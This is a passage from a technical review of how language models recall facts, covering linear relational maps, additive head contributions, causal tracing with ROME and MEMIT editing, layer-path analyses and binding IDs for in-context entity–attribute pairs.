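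The main pattern holds in newer models. On OLMo-3-7B, Rohweder and colleagues measured a faithfulness of 87.5% for capitals and 7.5% for fathers. They could also predict these scores without using the relation. They put each subject into the neutral prompt "{} is known for", used the model's derivatives to read out the words most associated with its vector, and checked how highly the answer ranked. Across 28 relations, this ranking correlated with faithfulness at 0.74. In six other models, the correlation ranged from 0.43 (GPT-J) to 0.69. Their explanation is that a relation looks linear when the answer is prominent in the subject vector, as a capital is for a country and a father usually isn't for a person. The evidence is correlational, and the prediction fails for relations with very few or very many possible answers. Geva and colleagues' attributes rate did not correlate positively with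 faithfulness (−0.40 in OLMo-3-7B and −0.10 in GPT-J), so a linear map can't necessarily read the answer from a vector full of related words.

Some of the failures may come from how Hernandez and colleagues estimate the map. Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, call the Jacobian approximation crude and train a probe instead. They find that linearity varies with the model, the layer and the wording of the relation. Hernandez and colleagues found that wording had little effect, but they tested this on only four relations. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) used more examples per relation and a different target, the answer's row in the output matrix. It found linear encoding where, by its account, Hernandez and colleagues had reported none. But a trained probe can find information that the model doesn't use, so these results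 don't show that GPT-J retrieves CEOs linearly.

Linear readability may also matter for learning. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) taught models new relations that build on facts they already had. The linear readability of those facts before fine-tuning predicted generalisation better than the models' ability to recall them did.

### Adding up partial answers

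In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied the components that produce the answer, mainly in Pythia-2.8b. They used 106 handwritten prompts, such as "Fact: England has the capital city of", covering 10 relations. They counted a prompt as correct if the answer was among the model's top ten tokens, though it usually ranked first.

Chughtai and colleagues use direct logit attribution. Because the residual stream is a sum and the output matrix is linear, each component's output adds some amount to each token's logit, if we ignore normalisation. They also split each head's contribution by the position it reads from, which separates what a head takes from "England" from what it takes from "has the capital city of". *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same kind of split.

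They describe four kinds of contribution to the final position:

- Subject heads read mainly from the subject and promote its attributes, whether or not the prompt asks for them. One head promotes "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the prompt asks for his country.
- Relation heads read mainly from the relation and promote many possible answers, such as a range of cities for a capital prompt. They hardly favor the right one.
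- Mixed heads read from both.
- MLP layers at the final position also promote many answers that fit the relation, without favoring the right one.

A head counts as a subject head for a relation if, on average, the subject accounts for more than ten times as much of its contribution to the answer's logit as the relation does. Relation heads have the opposite ratio, and heads in between are mixed. Chughtai and colleagues admit these boundaries are somewhat arbitrary.

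One mixed head, in layer 22, shows how the addition works. For "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", it adds 0.397 to the logit of "basketball" from the subject and 1.026 from the relation. The relation adds more to "games" (1.082), but the subject adds less, so "basketball" has the higher total, 1.427 to 1.354.

The same thing happens across components. Subject heads promote things connected with England, relation heads and MLP layers promote cities, and both groups promote "London". Chughtai and colleagues call a computation additive if several components each raise the right answer, their outputs differ in kind, and they reinforce one another on that answer. Additivity also explains why some odd wrong answers rank highly. After "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", the model ranks "France" first, "Belgium" second and "Paris" third.

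Across the dataset, subject heads supply 18% of the correct answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP layers 30%. These shares leave out several components that lower this logit. To test whether the contributions matter, Chughtai and colleagues removed each group's direct effect on the logits, so that other components could not compensate. The table gives the resulting increase in loss for four of the eight relations they report. Loss is higher when the model assigns less probability to the correct answer.

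| Relation | Original loss | No subject heads | No relation heads | No mixed heads | No MLP layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital city | 1.41 | +67% | +206% | +91% | +223% |
| Landmark's country | 0.51 | +250% | +710% | +375% | +207% |
| Athlete's sport | 0.68 | +17% | +254% | +346% | +483% |
| Food's main nutrient | 1.60 | +191% | +11% | +69% | +189% |

For capitals, the original loss corresponds to a typical probability of about 24% for the right answer. That probability falls to about 9% without the subject heads and about 1% without the relation heads or the MLP layers. Each group usually matters, but the 11% and 17% increases are small, and which group matters most depends on the relation. The experiment doesn't quite establish that no group suffices alone. Testing that would require keeping one group, removing the others, and measuring how often the model still answers correctly.

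The additive account may explain why Geva and colleagues' test, which counts an extraction event only when the answer ranks first, found none for some of GPT-J's correct answers. It also gives the relation a larger role, since the relation tokens directly promote possible answers as well as helping the final position query the subject. Chughtai and colleagues say that the GPT-2 small circuit omits a similar contribution. The circuit explains why the model ranks "Mary" above "John", but not why it predicts a name at all.

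A brief check on GPT-J found all three kinds of head, but in Pythia-6.9b the contributions were less independent. One head there reads only from the relation tokens, yet promotes "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. When the researchers blocked the relation tokens from attending to the subject, the head promoted the same sports for every athlete, so information about the athlete had already reached the relation tokens. This is direct evidence, in another model, for the indirect route that may keep GPT-J's recall partly working when the final position can't attend to the subject. Chughtai and colleagues expect larger models to use more sophisticated circuits than the one they describe.

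### Do the two accounts fit together?

In theory, the linear-map and additive accounts fit together well. If a head's attention weights stay fixed, it copies information from the subject by multiplying the subject vector s by a matrix, and the sum over many heads is also a matrix times s. Relation heads and MLP layers whose output doesn't depend on the subject add a constant b. The total is Ws + b, where Ws is the subject's contribution and b is the relation's.

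Rohweder and colleagues tested something close to this on OLMo-3-7B. For 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, they built one map for capitals and another for largest cities. The capital map produced the correct capital for 12 countries. It still produced 12 when they kept its b but replaced its Ws with the one from the largest-city map. With b alone, it produced none. So b seems to specify the relation and Ws the subject, and the answer requires both, much as in the additive account. The swap also suggests that W is less specific to its relation than "one map per relation" implies. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that the maps compress well and rely on properties that recur across relations. But the map misses ten capitals that OLMo-3-7B gets right.

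The two accounts also cover different parts of the computation. Hernandez and colleagues start from the vector after layer 3 for capitals, and at layer 11 or earlier for every relation. Much of the subject enrichment happens after that, so W has to approximate the remaining enrichment as well as the extraction. This may be why a landmark's country is one of the clearest examples of additive readout in Pythia-2.8b but scores only 0.36 for linearity in GPT-J. The readout could be additive while the enrichment before it is nonlinear. The comparison is loose, because Chughtai and colleagues used seven landmarks, including the Eiffel Tower, and Hernandez and colleagues started from 836. The additive study also has no relation whose answers are people's names, so it doesn't explain the worst failures of the linear maps.

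Even a perfect map would describe only the relationship between input and output, and many different arrangements of heads and MLP layers could produce the same W and b. According to Rohweder and colleagues' summary, *All or None* (2024) shows formally that, under suitable conditions, relational linearity holds either in every model that makes the same predictions or in none of them. If we find it, we therefore can't use it to identify which of those models' internal mechanisms we are looking at.

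Hernandez and colleagues found that the linear map often gave a different answer from the model when the prompt contained a falsehood. They gave GPT-J prompts that repeat a false statement, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", before asking for the capital again. The model gave the true answer only 2% of the time, while the linear map, applied to the last mention of the subject, gave it 54% of the time. The map is therefore useful for detecting knowledge that the model has but doesn't express. However, it can describe information available in the subject vector without describing how the model arrived at "Oslo".

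Chughtai and colleagues' account is closer to the level of individual components, but it doesn't explain how the MLP layers come to promote cities or how the relation steers the heads that read the subject. In Pythia-2.8b, they found little sign of the query that Geva and colleagues had proposed. Only a handful of heads changed their attention to the subject in an interpretable way when the relation changed, and all of these heads dealt with countries. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026), which studies facts that change over time, gives the query a larger role. Changing the relation changed which heads read from the subject, and those heads helped cause the correct prediction. A simple sum of independent subject and relation contributions leaves out this interaction. A linear map also leaves it out, because the relation is fixed before W is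 computed.

"Extraction" therefore probably covers several operations that run partly in parallel, some through the relation tokens. The model may also have more than one way to prepare the subject vector. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) reports that, for most facts tested in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, at least two different sets of layers could each prepare the subject vector well enough for the model to answer correctly. A map that starts at layer 3 would not distinguish between these sets.

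## What happens during subject enrichment: neurons, layers and fact editing

Neither readout account explains how the vector at "Music" comes to contain "Apple". Geva and colleagues' knockouts point to the early MLP layers, but zeroing a layer can only show that the model depends on it. The best-known attempt to go further, made a year before their study, traced facts to particular MLP layers and rewrote them there. Much of the later work debates what the success of those rewrites means.

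### Tracing facts to the middle layers

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching that uses noise as the contrast instead of a second prompt. The method runs the same prompt three times, for example "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the clean run, the researchers save every internal vector. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", so the model mostly loses track of the subject and stops predicting "Seattle". The third run has the same noise, but they put back one clean vector, at one token and one layer, and let the model compute the rest. The effect of that vector is

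indirect effect = P(Seattle | noise, one clean vector restored) − P(Seattle | noise)

They averaged this over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knows. The noise reduced the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Putting back the vector at the last subject token after layer 15 recovered 8.7 percentage points. Restoring vectors from late layers at the final position also had large effects, as expected, because the model computes its answer from them. The strong effect at the subject, much earlier in the network, was a new finding.

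To find the components responsible, the researchers restored MLP and attention outputs separately. Restoring a single layer's output made almost no difference, so they restored ten layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered 1.6.

In a further test, the researchers restored a clean vector but kept that token's MLP outputs frozen at their corrupted values. Clean vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those from higher layers kept most of theirs. An early vector therefore helps only because later MLP layers process it. Freezing the attention outputs did not produce this pattern.

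The averages hide some odd cases. For "Windows Media Player", the model relies on the token "Windows" to recall the manufacturer, and it does not depend on "Electric" to recall that Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters in Tokyo. The model seems to infer where Madame de Montesson died mainly from the word "Madame", which looks more like the guesswork that Saynova and colleagues later found than like a memorised fact.

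The traces for GPT-J look similar, except that attention in the first few layers has a larger effect at the last subject token. Meng and colleagues suggest two possible reasons, but their traces don't show which is right. The attention weights may hold part of the factual knowledge, or GPT-J may have to combine the tokens of a name within a layer or two because it has only 28 layers.

From these results they proposed an account much like the one Geva and colleagues later gave, in which the middle MLP layers add memorised properties to the subject vector and attention copies those properties to the final position. They also conjectured that the order of the middle layers hardly matters, so any of them could store any fact equally well.

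### Rewriting a fact in one layer

Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), tests this conjecture by changing a fact in a single MLP layer. It treats the layer's second matrix, W, as a memory that pairs keys with values. A key is the layer's intermediate activation vector, which identifies the subject, and a value is the layer's output, which carries the subject's properties. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, the researchers need a key k\*, a value v\* and a new matrix that maps k\* to v\*.

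They get k\* by averaging the activations at "Needle" over 50 short random texts that end with the name. They find v\* by gradient descent, searching for an output vector that makes the model continue the prompt with "Paris". A penalty discourages changes to what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a", so that the tower remains a tower. They then replace W with

W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*) · (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

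where C summarises the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text. The first factor, v\* − Wk\*, is the gap between the output they want and the output the layer gives now. The second is a row of numbers that measures how much an incoming key resembles k\*, scaled so that k\* itself scores exactly 1. For the Space Needle, the layer therefore outputs v\*. For any other subject, it adds the same gap multiplied by the resemblance. Including C⁻¹ discounts directions that many keys share, which keeps the resemblance low for most subjects. The edit is rank-one because it adds the product of one column and one row.

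Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 2,000 false facts in GPT-J. After the edit, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one for 99.9% of the original prompts and 99.1% of paraphrases. For similar subjects that share the old answer, the true answer was still more probable 78.9% of the time, compared with 83.0% before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer scored 100% on the original prompts but only 10.3% on similar subjects. In GPT-2 XL, they tried edits at many combinations of layer and token, and those made at the last subject token around layer 18 carried over best to paraphrases. This was close to where the traces peaked, which they took as evidence that they understood both where and how the model stores facts.

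A successful edit shows that one layer can introduce a fact that later layers will use, but not that the original fact was stored there, because the optimisation that finds v\* doesn't use the model's own record of Seattle. The edits also work in only one direction. Changing the Space Needle's city doesn't change how the model completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", which needs a second edit. One would expect this from a memory with the subject as its key.

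Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the method to edit thousands of facts at once and called it MEMIT. They repeated the test with frozen MLP outputs on GPT-J and chose to edit layers 3 to 8, because freezing the MLP outputs made less difference after layer 8. For each fact, MEMIT calculates what the vector at the last subject token should be after layer 8. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the difference between the current vector and this target, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. MEMIT recomputes the vectors after each step because changing one layer alters the input to the next.

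After MEMIT edited 10,000 facts in GPT-J, the model reached 96.7% accuracy on the edited prompts and 89.7% on paraphrases. Applying ROME 10,000 times in a row gave 21.0% on the edited prompts, below the unedited model's 26.4%, and accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 27.0% to 0.9%.

*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that MEMIT also increasingly damages neighbouring facts in GPT-J as edits are made one after another. It conjectures that single-layer edits destabilise the model because each fact is spread over several layers. MEMIT's advantage could also come from keeping the change to each layer small, which was the reason Meng and Sen Sharma gave for spreading edits. The advantage is therefore weak evidence of where the facts were originally stored.

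### Where tracing points and where editing works

Tracing and editing results in GPT-2 XL matched when averaged over facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared the two for each of 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. Layer 6 had become the default place to edit GPT-J because of the average traces, but many facts had their strongest trace elsewhere, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If an edit works by overwriting the stored fact, editing layer 6 should work better for facts with a strong trace at layer 6.

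They measured success with a rewrite score,

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the new, false answer. A score of 1 means that the edit raised this probability all the way to 100%. At layer 6, the correlation between the rewrite score and the tracing effect was −0.13, which is weak and in the wrong direction. At most other layers it was close to zero.

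They then tried to predict the score from the choice of layer and from the tracing effect. For ROME, the layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. The two together explained 94.8%.

A possible objection to these figures is that nearly every edit succeeded, which leaves little variation for tracing to predict. ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues ran the same analysis with other measures, editing methods and goals, and several of these leave much more variation to explain. The table shows some of the GPT-J results as shares of variance explained.

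| Goal of the edit | Method | Measured on | Layer alone | Layer and tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a false fact | ROME | Edited prompt | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| Insert a false fact | ROME | Paraphrases | 27.9% | 30.3% |
| Insert a false fact | Fine-tuning, one layer | Edited prompt | 75.6% | 75.8% |
| Erase the true fact | ROME | Edited prompt | 85.7% | 85.8% |
| Force the true answer despite noise | Fine-tuning, five layers | Edited prompt | 63.4% | 66.6% |

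On paraphrases, the layer explains little more than a quarter of the variance, and tracing adds only 2.4 points. For erasure, tracing adds nothing statistically detectable. This result is the hardest to reconcile with localized storage, because deleting a fact should depend on where it is, even if a new fact might fit anywhere. Tracing adds the most, 3.2 points, on the task in the last row, where the researchers train the model to give the right answer despite noise added to the subject, which is almost the same set-up as causal tracing.

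To check whether each fact is spread so widely that every edit hits part of it, Hase and colleagues looked at the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers. Tracing was no more useful for those. They got similar results with GPT-2 XL, with another dataset, and when they located facts by zeroing MLP outputs instead of restoring them.

Hase and colleagues' explanation is that tracing finds the vectors that carry information about the answer while the model runs, whereas editing finds places where a change to the weights can alter the answer. An edit in one layer may override what five or ten other layers contribute, so an edit could insert a fact at any of many layers even though the model stores it in only some of them. They find this surprising because transformers usually perform much worse when their layers are swapped.

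This is close to what Meng and colleagues had conjectured about the middle layers, so it doesn't contradict all of the earlier account. Tracing also correctly identified the last subject token as the position to edit. But Hase and colleagues do undermine the use of successful edits to confirm where a fact was stored.

### Looking for facts in single neurons

Each layer of GPT-J has thousands of neurons, the individual entries of the MLP's intermediate activation vector. If a few of them held each fact, researchers could describe enrichment as a list of neurons and what they respond to. Meng and colleagues tested an editing method based on this idea, from Dai and colleagues' work on "knowledge neurons". It uses gradients to select the neurons most associated with a fact, then changes their output weights. In GPT-2 XL, the edited model preferred the new answer for 28.7% of prompts, up from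 22.2% with no edit. ROME, which changes the whole matrix slightly, scored 100%. The selected neurons did not control the facts, though a better way of selecting neurons might do more.

In *Fact Finding* (2023), Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to explain how a model's neurons look up a fact, using the narrow task of matching athletes to their sports. They did not fully explain the lookup. Hochman and colleagues (2026) cite the work for the step before the lookup, in which early attention layers gather the tokens of a name at its last token. The MLP layers need this step because "Jordan" alone does not identify a basketball player. Hochman and colleagues still describe the transformations that follow as largely unmapped.

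A single neuron often responds to many unrelated things, so Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, worked with features instead. They used Gemma-2-2B, which is slightly smaller than the models in most of this research. The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network trained to imitate the MLP layers using a large dictionary of units, only a few of which are active at a time. Friedman and Song used MEMIT to change the Eiffel Tower's location in the model from Paris to Rome, then compared the active features before and after the edit. They reasoned that features whose role changed should be related to the edited fact.

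Across 500 single edits, 94.4% of the feature nodes in the edited model's graph counted as newly active. Friedman and Song then kept only changes larger than nearly all of those that the same edit caused on prompts about other subjects, which left 14.0%. Changing one feature by hand rarely affected the answer, because the transcoder splits a concept across several features, but changing a whole group did affect it. Changing the top 5% of features in Friedman and Song's ranking raised the score of the new answer by 9.98, compared with 5.90 for an equal number of features chosen by overall influence.

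These features are better evidence about readout than about enrichment. In the Eiffel Tower example, most of the features that disappeared were at the final position in layers 15 to 25, well after the model has processed the name. The transcoder also imitates the edited model less well. On edited prompts, a score for how fully its features account for the output fell by about 0.3, so the features don't capture some of the edit's effect.

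### Minimal paths through the layers

Hochman and colleagues asked which layers, rather than which neurons, have to process a name before the model can answer. Their main example is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model should continue with "German". They used two patching operations.

The first, called lock, finds where the processing can stop. The researchers copy the vectors at "Angela Merkel" after some layer into the same positions in all later layers, so that those layers can't change them. They look for the earliest layer at which the model still answers "German", which is layer 9 in their illustration.

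The second operation, isolate, tests whether the model needs every layer up to that point. It uses a contrasting prompt, "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", which gives "English". To test a path through layers 4 and 8, the operation feeds the embeddings of "Angela Merkel" straight into layer 4 and that layer's output straight into layer 8. The skipped layers get the vectors from the Bill Gates run, so any other position that reads the name at those layers gets the vectors for Gates instead of Merkel. If the answer is still "German", the model doesn't need the correct vectors in the skipped layers.

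A greedy search builds the path by starting from the embeddings and repeatedly jumping to the highest layer it can reach without losing the answer. In the illustration, jumping to layer 5 gives the wrong answer, "English", but jumping to layer 4 works. The next jump goes from the output of layer 4 to layer 8, and the search continues until the vectors are good enough to lock. Every layer on the resulting path is needed, though a shorter path may exist.

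Hochman and colleagues ran this on 2,000 prompts per model, all of which the model answers correctly with a single token. They then repeated the search without requiring the path to finish by the earliest sufficient layer, to see whether later layers could serve the same function.

| Measurement | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Average layer where the primary path ends | 4.61 | 7.97 |
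| Average length of the primary path, counting the embedding | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Primary paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Average number of layers skipped | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Facts with a different alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average layer where the alternative path ends | 13.93 | 18.06 |
| Average length of the alternative path | 9.47 | 10.47 |

The paper's title calls factual retrieval non-contiguous, which fits Qwen3 8B better than Llama, where two thirds of the primary paths use every layer up to the end of the path. The more general findings are that a fact usually takes several layers to compute and that the computation can finish very early. In Llama, the vectors at the name are often ready after about six of the 32 layers, although a few facts take until layer 15 or 20.

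Geva and colleagues found that the attributes rate keeps rising well beyond such depths in GPT-J. The two results are compatible, since a vector may be sufficient for one answer long before many attributes can be read from it. The prompts also differ in word order. Most of Hochman and colleagues' prompts put the relation before the name, as in "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", so the vectors at the name can already reflect what the prompt asks for. This isn't possible in "Beats Music is owned by", where the name comes first. Hochman and colleagues found no strong effect of word order, but their sample of name-first prompts was small.

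In another experiment, Hochman and colleagues gave all later layers the finished vector from the end of the path, but replaced the name's earlier vectors with those for Gates. Llama then failed on 44.5% of the facts and Qwen on 56.1%. Other positions must therefore read the name while it is only partly processed, so enrichment and extraction overlap. In half of Llama's primary paths, at least one layer had to pass information about the name to later positions. About 15% of paths in both models needed this as early as the first layer, which the researchers did not expect.

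The models also don't seem to identify the entity first and then look up its attributes. The researchers used the technique from *Patchscopes* to try to make each model write out the full name from the vectors along each path. This worked for only 12.9% of Llama's primary paths and 9.1% of Qwen's. The technique may miss some cases, but if the models do form a vector that names the person, the technique usually can't decode it.

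The alternative paths need more caution. Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that the model may never use them in an ordinary run, and their depth depends on the method. When the skipped layers received the latest vector from the path instead of Gates's vector, Llama's alternative paths ended at layer 17.73 on average instead of 13.93, while the depth of the primary paths hardly changed. Still, for about a third of the facts, joining the start of a primary path to the end of an alternative one produced another working path. The researchers regard their count of paths as a lower bound because a greedy search misses many combinations.

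They suggest that their results explain why tracing fails to predict whether an edit will succeed. If recalling a fact takes several transformations, an edit can succeed by changing any one that is necessary, whether or not the knowledge is stored there. They ran no editing experiments, so we have to judge this explanation against other evidence.

Hase and colleagues' results only partly fit this account. ROME worked in GPT-J at layers 13, 17, 21 and 25 of 28. If GPT-J is like Llama and Qwen, these layers come long after the primary path has ended for most facts, so an edit there would not change a necessary stage of the computation. The alternative paths extend to later layers, but on average not as late as these, and the model may not use them.

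One of Hochman and colleagues' experiments supports the override explanation better. They let the primary path run to its end, then replaced the vectors at the name in all later layers with those for the contrasting subject. Both models lost the correct answer for more than 99% of facts. Changes in later layers could therefore still alter the answer after the path was complete, so an edit to a late layer could do the same. To decide between the explanations, an experiment would need to edit the same facts in the same model at layers on and off their minimal paths, and check whether the edits on the path work better.

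### Facts in the embeddings

All of this work assumes that the weights of the MLP layers, or at least of some layers, hold the facts. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* proposes that the embeddings can hold them instead, with the MLP only selecting the fact relevant to the prompt. Suppose a model has to recall each person's birthplace, occupation and language. One person's embedding could combine the vectors for "London", "physicist" and "English". Given the relation "birthplace", the MLP would let the "London" component through and suppress the others, without needing any information specific to that person.

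The paper proves that this works in a one-layer transformer. With N subjects and R relations, an embedding of 6R log N + 1 dimensions is enough, with an MLP whose width grows in proportion to R log N. If the embeddings are random vectors, the attention and MLP weights have to store the facts, so the number of weights must grow roughly in proportion to N × R. Structured embeddings therefore allow a smaller MLP, but the total number of parameters is similar because the embedding table has a row for every subject.

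Training produced solutions of this kind. The researchers trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects, with up to 16 relations. Models that could learn their embeddings memorised all the facts with 128 numbers per embedding. When the researchers froze the embeddings at random values, the models needed 512 numbers per embedding to memorise 16 relations.

In the most convincing test, the researchers froze the network after training, invented a new set of random facts, and calculated subject embeddings that would encode them. The frozen MLP produced the new answers with substantial accuracy, which it could not have done if it had memorised the old facts.

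The errors support the same conclusion. When the embeddings were too small to hold everything, 78 to 84% of the wrong answers were true of the subject but belonged to a different relation, such as the person's occupation instead of their birthplace, compared with 0.37% expected by chance.

All of this evidence comes from a controlled one-layer model with one token per subject and facts that have no pattern. For pretrained models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, the paper has only correlational evidence from trained probes, which worked best about 50 to 80% of the way through the network. For facts about people, the probes' score (1 if the right answer always ranks first) rose from 0.44 at the input to 0.69 at the best layer. So the embeddings contain some of the structure, and the layers add to it or make it easier to read.

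Multi-token names are also a problem for the theory, because "Angela Merkel" has no single embedding that could hold her attributes. The paper suggests that real models may build the combined vector in intermediate layers, which again leaves open how they build it.

The selecting MLP has no obvious counterpart at the subject in GPT-J either, because the MLP layers at "Music" run before the model reaches "is owned by". The paper's proof also allows attention heads to do the selecting, though the embedding must then be slightly larger. If the heads do this in GPT-J, the geometric account would describe how they use an enriched vector, and the MLP layers might still store the facts that enrich it.

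## Binding IDs: how LLaMA and Pythia models keep entity and attribute together

Weights and embeddings can hold facts learned in training, but not a pairing that first appears in the prompt. *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) studies such pairings using short texts about two people. In one example, Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand. When asked which city Bob lives in, the model should answer "Bangkok". In this task, called CAPITALS, every name, country and capital is a single token. To answer correctly, the model must record in its internal vectors which country goes with which person.

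Most of the results come from LLaMA-30B, a larger relative of Llama-7B. A few come from models with 13 or 65 billion parameters.

### The hypothesis

Feng and Steinhardt propose that the model keeps track of the pairs in four steps:

1. For each pair in the text, the model forms an abstract label, the binding ID, which doesn't depend on the particular name or country. The first pair gets ID 0 and the second gets ID 1.
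2. The vectors at "Alice" encode both Alice and ID 0.
3. The vectors at "France" encode both France and ID 0.
4. When the question mentions Alice, the model retrieves the attribute that has the same ID as Alice.

Under the hypothesis, these vectors also contain nothing else that affects the answer. This is a strong claim because "France" comes after "Alice", so an attention head could copy the name to that position. If the hypothesis is right, the model doesn't use any such copy.

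### Two predictions

The first prediction is factorizability, which means that each token's vectors can be swapped separately for those of a token with the same role in another text. Suppose a second text begins "Carol lives in the capital city of Japan". "France" and "Japan" should both have ID 0, so replacing the vectors at "France" with those at "Japan" should make the model pair Alice with Japan and answer "Tokyo".

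Feng and Steinhardt tested this with activation patching on two-pair texts. They replaced a token's vectors in all layers at once and kept the vectors at the text's other tokens at their original values. For names, they also replaced the vectors at the following token, because they found that it also carries binding information.

The results matched the prediction. Replacing the first person's country changed the answer about that person to the new country's capital and left the answer about the second person unchanged. When both the first name and the first country were replaced, a question about the new name gave the new capital. A question about the old name gave roughly uniform predictions, as expected when no vectors for that person remain in the text.

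The second prediction, position independence, is that the model finds the attribute by its ID and not by its place in the text. To test it, the researchers had to move a vector without changing its content. The design of LLaMA and Pythia models makes this possible. They use rotary position embeddings, which leave position out of the residual stream. Instead, every attention head rotates its queries and keys by an amount that depends on the token's position. The match between a query at position m and a key at position n is

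match = (R(m) W_q x_m)ᵀ (R(n) W_k x_n)

where x_m and x_n are the vectors at the two positions, W_q and W_k are the head's query and key matrices, and R is the rotation. If the researchers replace R(n) with the rotation for another position, the head processes the same vector as though it were somewhere else.

The researchers moved the two names past each other one position at a time until they had traded places, then did the same with the countries. If the model used position to pair names with countries, its answers should have reversed by the end. Moving the names changed almost nothing, and moving the countries had a small, gradual effect because the model gives a country's capital a higher probability when the country is in a later position, whichever person the question is about.

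Feng and Steinhardt treat this effect as a bias, not as part of binding. Rotary embeddings tend to reduce attention to distant tokens, which would favor whichever country comes later. The bias can also be removed without knowing the right answers, for example by giving all the countries the same position. Feng and Steinhardt correct for it in their reported accuracies by subtracting each answer's median log probability across contexts and questions. They compute these accuracies by comparing only the candidate answers for the pairs in the text, so the accuracies don't measure how often the model would write "Paris".

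The position test is good evidence that the model doesn't look up the country by its current position. But because the test moves vectors that the model computed while the text was in its original order, the model may still have assigned the IDs by counting the pairs. On the separate question of how far retrieval depends on order in the list, *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) reports that order becomes unreliable in the middle of longer lists.

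### IDs as vectors that add

The two predictions don't specify how a vector combines its content with its ID. Feng and Steinhardt propose that the model adds them:

entity vector = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

attribute vector = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

Here f_E(e) represents the entity e, f_A(a) represents the attribute a, and k is the number of the pair. Each ID corresponds to two vectors, b_E(k) for the entity and b_A(k) for the attribute, which need not be equal.

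The researchers can't measure these ID vectors directly, but they can estimate the differences between them. They average the vectors at the second country over many texts and subtract the average at the first country. Since the countries are random, their content cancels out, leaving

Δ_A(1) = b_A(1) − b_A(0)

They calculate Δ_E(1) for the names in the same way, using 500 samples per estimate. Adding Δ_A(1) to the vector at "France" and subtracting it from the vector at "Thailand" should swap the two countries' IDs without changing which country each vector represents.

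An invented example shows why this should swap the answers. Suppose each vector has three numbers. The first identifies the person, the second the country, and the third is the ID, which is 1 for the first pair and −1 for the second. For simplicity, names and countries share the same ID numbers. Alice is (1, 0, 1), the sum of her content (1, 0, 0) and her ID (0, 0, 1). Subtracting the first ID from the second gives (0, 0, −2). Suppose the model multiplies the person's third number by each country's third number and chooses the country with the larger product.

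| Change | Alice | Bob | France | Thailand | Answer for Alice | Answer for Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | (2, 0, −1) | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 2, −1) | Paris | Bangkok |
| Swap the countries' IDs | (1, 0, 1) | (2, 0, −1) | (0, 1, −1) | (0, 2, 1) | Bangkok | Paris |
| Swap the names' IDs | (1, 0, −1) | (2, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 2, −1) | Bangkok | Paris |
| Swap both | (1, 0, −1) | (2, 0, 1) | (0, 1, −1) | (0, 2, 1) | Paris | Bangkok |

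In the second row, Alice's third number is 1. Its product is now −1 with France's and 1 with Thailand's, so the model answers Thailand. Swapping both sets of IDs restores the original answers because each person's number again matches their original country's.

Feng and Steinhardt call the real version of this test a mean intervention. The table gives the accuracies for LLaMA-30B, with the original pairing always counted as correct. The control columns use random vectors of the same length as the estimated differences.

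| IDs changed | First person | Second person | First person, random vectors | Second person, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 | – | – |
| Countries | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Names | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The scores near zero are the most informative, because an edit that only destroyed the binding information would leave the model guessing between two answers, with an accuracy of about 0.5. The model instead almost always chose the other person's city. General damage also does not easily explain why accuracy recovers when both sets of IDs change. Random vectors of the same size had little effect, so the edit's direction matters.

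The edited pairings also affect further reasoning. In a harder task, the text describes Elizabeth only as living in the capital city of France. The question lists the favorite color of the person living in each of several cities, then asks which color Elizabeth likes. Without edits, LLaMA-65B scored 0.73 and 0.79 for the two people. Swapping either set of IDs alone lowered the scores to between 0.24 and 0.28, and swapping both brought them back to 0.71 and 0.77. A score of 0.25 is roughly what we should expect if the model reasons from the swapped pairing about as well as from the original.

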